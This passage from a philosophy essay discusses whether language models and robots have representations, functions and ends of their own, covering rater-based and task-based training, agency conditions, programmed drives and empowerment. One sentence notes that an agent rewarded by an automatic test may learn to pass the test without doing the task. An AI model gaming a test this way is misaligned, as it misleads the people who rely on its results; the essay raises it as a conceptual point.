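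But the rating affects the weights directly, while the truth affects them only through what the raters believe. The frog's case is different, because food itself kept the frog's ancestors alive. If the raters have not heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw". On a theory that looks for the condition behind success, the model's answer might therefore represent what raters accept rather than what is so. Training on the results of tasks can remove this intermediate step. Imagine an agent that has to get a document to a ministry in the Polish capital and earns its reward only when the document arrives:

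| Training | What the reward or loss depends on | "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The next token | Success, while most people write "Warsaw" |
| Human ratings | What the raters accept | Success, until the raters hear the news |
| Results of a task | Whether the document arrives | Failure |

Rewards for results can also have the wrong target. If the reward comes from an automatic test, the agent may learn to pass the test without doing the task, which would repeat the coin problem.

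Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model has intentional states, because it is a marginal part of training and models were already impressive without it. However, a small change can give an existing structure a new function. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Similarly, if a model has states that track facts to help predict text, fine-tuning could give those states the function of supporting true answers.

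*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related objection by asking whether language models could be just as successful without states that refer to the world. On a historical theory they could, because an accidental duplicate of a trained model would give the same answers but lack the history that reference requires. The objection is therefore a version of the Swampman problem and raises no special difficulty for machines.

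Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a model can acquire a function from the examples in a single prompt. A user might list some colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the code for navy blue. The model's weights do not change, but Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that the process is equivalent to a kind of learning. Since nothing persists after the prompt, it may be simpler to say that the answer derives its function from the user's intention.

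Coelho Mollo and Millière think cameras and bodies matter less than one might expect. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but its training did not reward it for being right about the world, so they conclude that its states do not refer to things in the world. SayCan attaches a language model to a robot that can fetch an apple on request. The model breaks the request into steps, but it did not learn from whether the robot got the apple, so on their account the robot's body adds nothing to what the model represents. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room to pick up objects with invented names such as "dax". Its reward depended on picking up the right object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that it represents the objects.

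Grindrod separates the meaning of a model's words from the content of its internal states. He argues that the words a model produces can be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. On this view, "Warsaw" refers to the city when a language model writes it, whether or not anything inside the model refers to the city.

### Purpose-structured behaviour

An agent built on a language model can plan a journey, book the tickets and change the plan when a train is cancelled. Barandiaran and Almendros call this behaviour *purpose-structured* because the model learned from texts in which people expressed their purposes. For example, a generated plan puts the booking before the departure because people's plans do. They also call the behaviour *purpose-bound* because fine-tuning keeps the output within limits that people can interpret as norms. They deny that the behaviour is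 purposeful, since the system has no concern for whether it achieves the goal.

Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for agency. A system must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. A language model does not sustain itself, and the training loss that shaped it is external to its operations. It meets the third condition only in part, because it responds to prompts but can also use its own output as further input. Engineers extend this ability by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of its own activity, but argue that they do not give it norms of its own.

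Part of their evidence is out of date. They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but current coding agents run tests and rewrite their program when it fails, without a further request. Such an agent compensates for disturbances and stops when the tests pass, which the docking robot could not do beside the heater. Its behaviour, at least, comes close to meeting Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for goal-directedness.

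But their argument does not depend on performance. A self-correcting agent still gets its task from a user and its habits from training, and nothing it does keeps it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model is not even affected by its own activity, since its weights stay the same when people use it. This is true after training, but during reinforcement learning a model's answers do change the weights that produce its later answers, much as acting out a habit strengthens it in an animal. Even then, the reward determines which answers become habits, whereas an animal's network of habits is supposed to partly determine which behaviours become habits.

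Someone who thinks of minds as systems that process representations would probably not accept the three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents on such a view. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are closer to this view, ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also think the answer matters morally, because on one important account, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied.

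### Programming a need

Engineers can try to give a machine ends by giving it needs. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to define reward by an organism's internal state. For a single variable *h* with a set point *h*\*, a simple version is

$$D(h) = |h^{*} - h|, \qquad r = D(h_{\text{before}}) - D(h_{\text{after}})$$

where *D* is the drive and *r* the reward. If the docking robot's set point is a charge of 80%, charging from 30% to 60% reduces the drive from 50 to 20 and earns a reward of 30. Running back down to 30% costs 30. The robot therefore gains nothing by draining its battery in order to recharge it, as it might if every charge earned a fixed reward.

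Ezequiel Di Paolo took a different approach in 2000 and linked a simulated robot's behaviour to the stability of its own network. The connections changed only when a neuron's activity left a certain range. He evolved robots that approached lights while keeping their neurons within that range. He then swapped the left and right light sensors, which the robots had never experienced during evolution. They turned away from the lights at first, but after a long period of change many of them began to approach lights again, although nobody had trained them to recover. Like Ashby's Homeostat, they had kept changing until they reached a new stable arrangement.

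Critics think such variables imitate needs without being needs. An engineer could set the desired charge to 0%, and the robot would drain its battery as reliably as it once filled it. If the set point for a person's body temperature were changed to 45°C, the person would die from reaching it, because the body's cells cannot survive that temperature. What is good for the person does not depend on the set point. In Di Paolo's robots, too, nothing falls apart when a neuron's activity leaves its range. Müller reports Di Paolo and colleagues' objection that artificial systems of this general kind have no desires because they do not have a precarious life.

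Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots have something to protect. This would make the set point less arbitrary, since a robot that didn't respond to its sensors' signals would tear. But a fragile robot that cannot repair itself still differs from an organism.

In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues demonstrated robots built from identical motorised bars that connect by magnets. The bars can join into a larger structure, which can then add bars it finds and shed broken ones. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it faster on a slope. The researchers call this process robot metabolism. These robots satisfy the organisational account of function better than the docking robot does, because they can replace some of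 the parts on which they depend. However, the bars come ready-made, with their motors and batteries, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. If a machine also made its parts, and fell apart when it stopped, defenders of the autonomy view would have little reason to deny that it has ends of its own, since they do not list carbon or cells among their conditions.

### Keeping options open

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that an agent could do without a list of needs if it kept its future influence high. They called this influence *empowerment* and defined it as the greatest mutual information that the agent could create between its actions *A* and what its sensors later register, *S*:

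$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

A simple example puts the docking robot on an open floor of square tiles. At each step it can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions, and its sensors detect which tile it is on. In three steps it can reach 25 tiles, so its empowerment is log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits. With enough charge for only one move, it can reach 5 tiles, which gives about 2.32 bits. With a flat battery it can reach only its own tile, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits. A robot that chooses actions to keep its empowerment high will therefore tend to recharge before it runs out, although nobody programmed it to value charge.

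The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Over a single step, a robot with one move left can reach the same 5 tiles as a fully charged one, so the measure gives it no reason to turn back. The engineer chooses how many steps to consider and which sensors count. A robot that could detect the colour of every tile might prefer a patterned floor to a plain one. The measure also gives a higher score when the robot can reach more places, but it doesn't favour any of them, so it explains why an agent would keep a means but not why it would use it.

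Critics of programmed needs can object to empowerment for the same reason. Someone programmed the robot to maximise it, and an engineer could make the robot minimise it instead. Empowerment may still be a useful measure. In 2025, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner estimated it for agents built on language models, in language games and web browsing, and found that it correlated strongly with average task performance. But an agent can score highly even when other people set all of its tasks, so a high score doesn't show that the agent has ends of its own.
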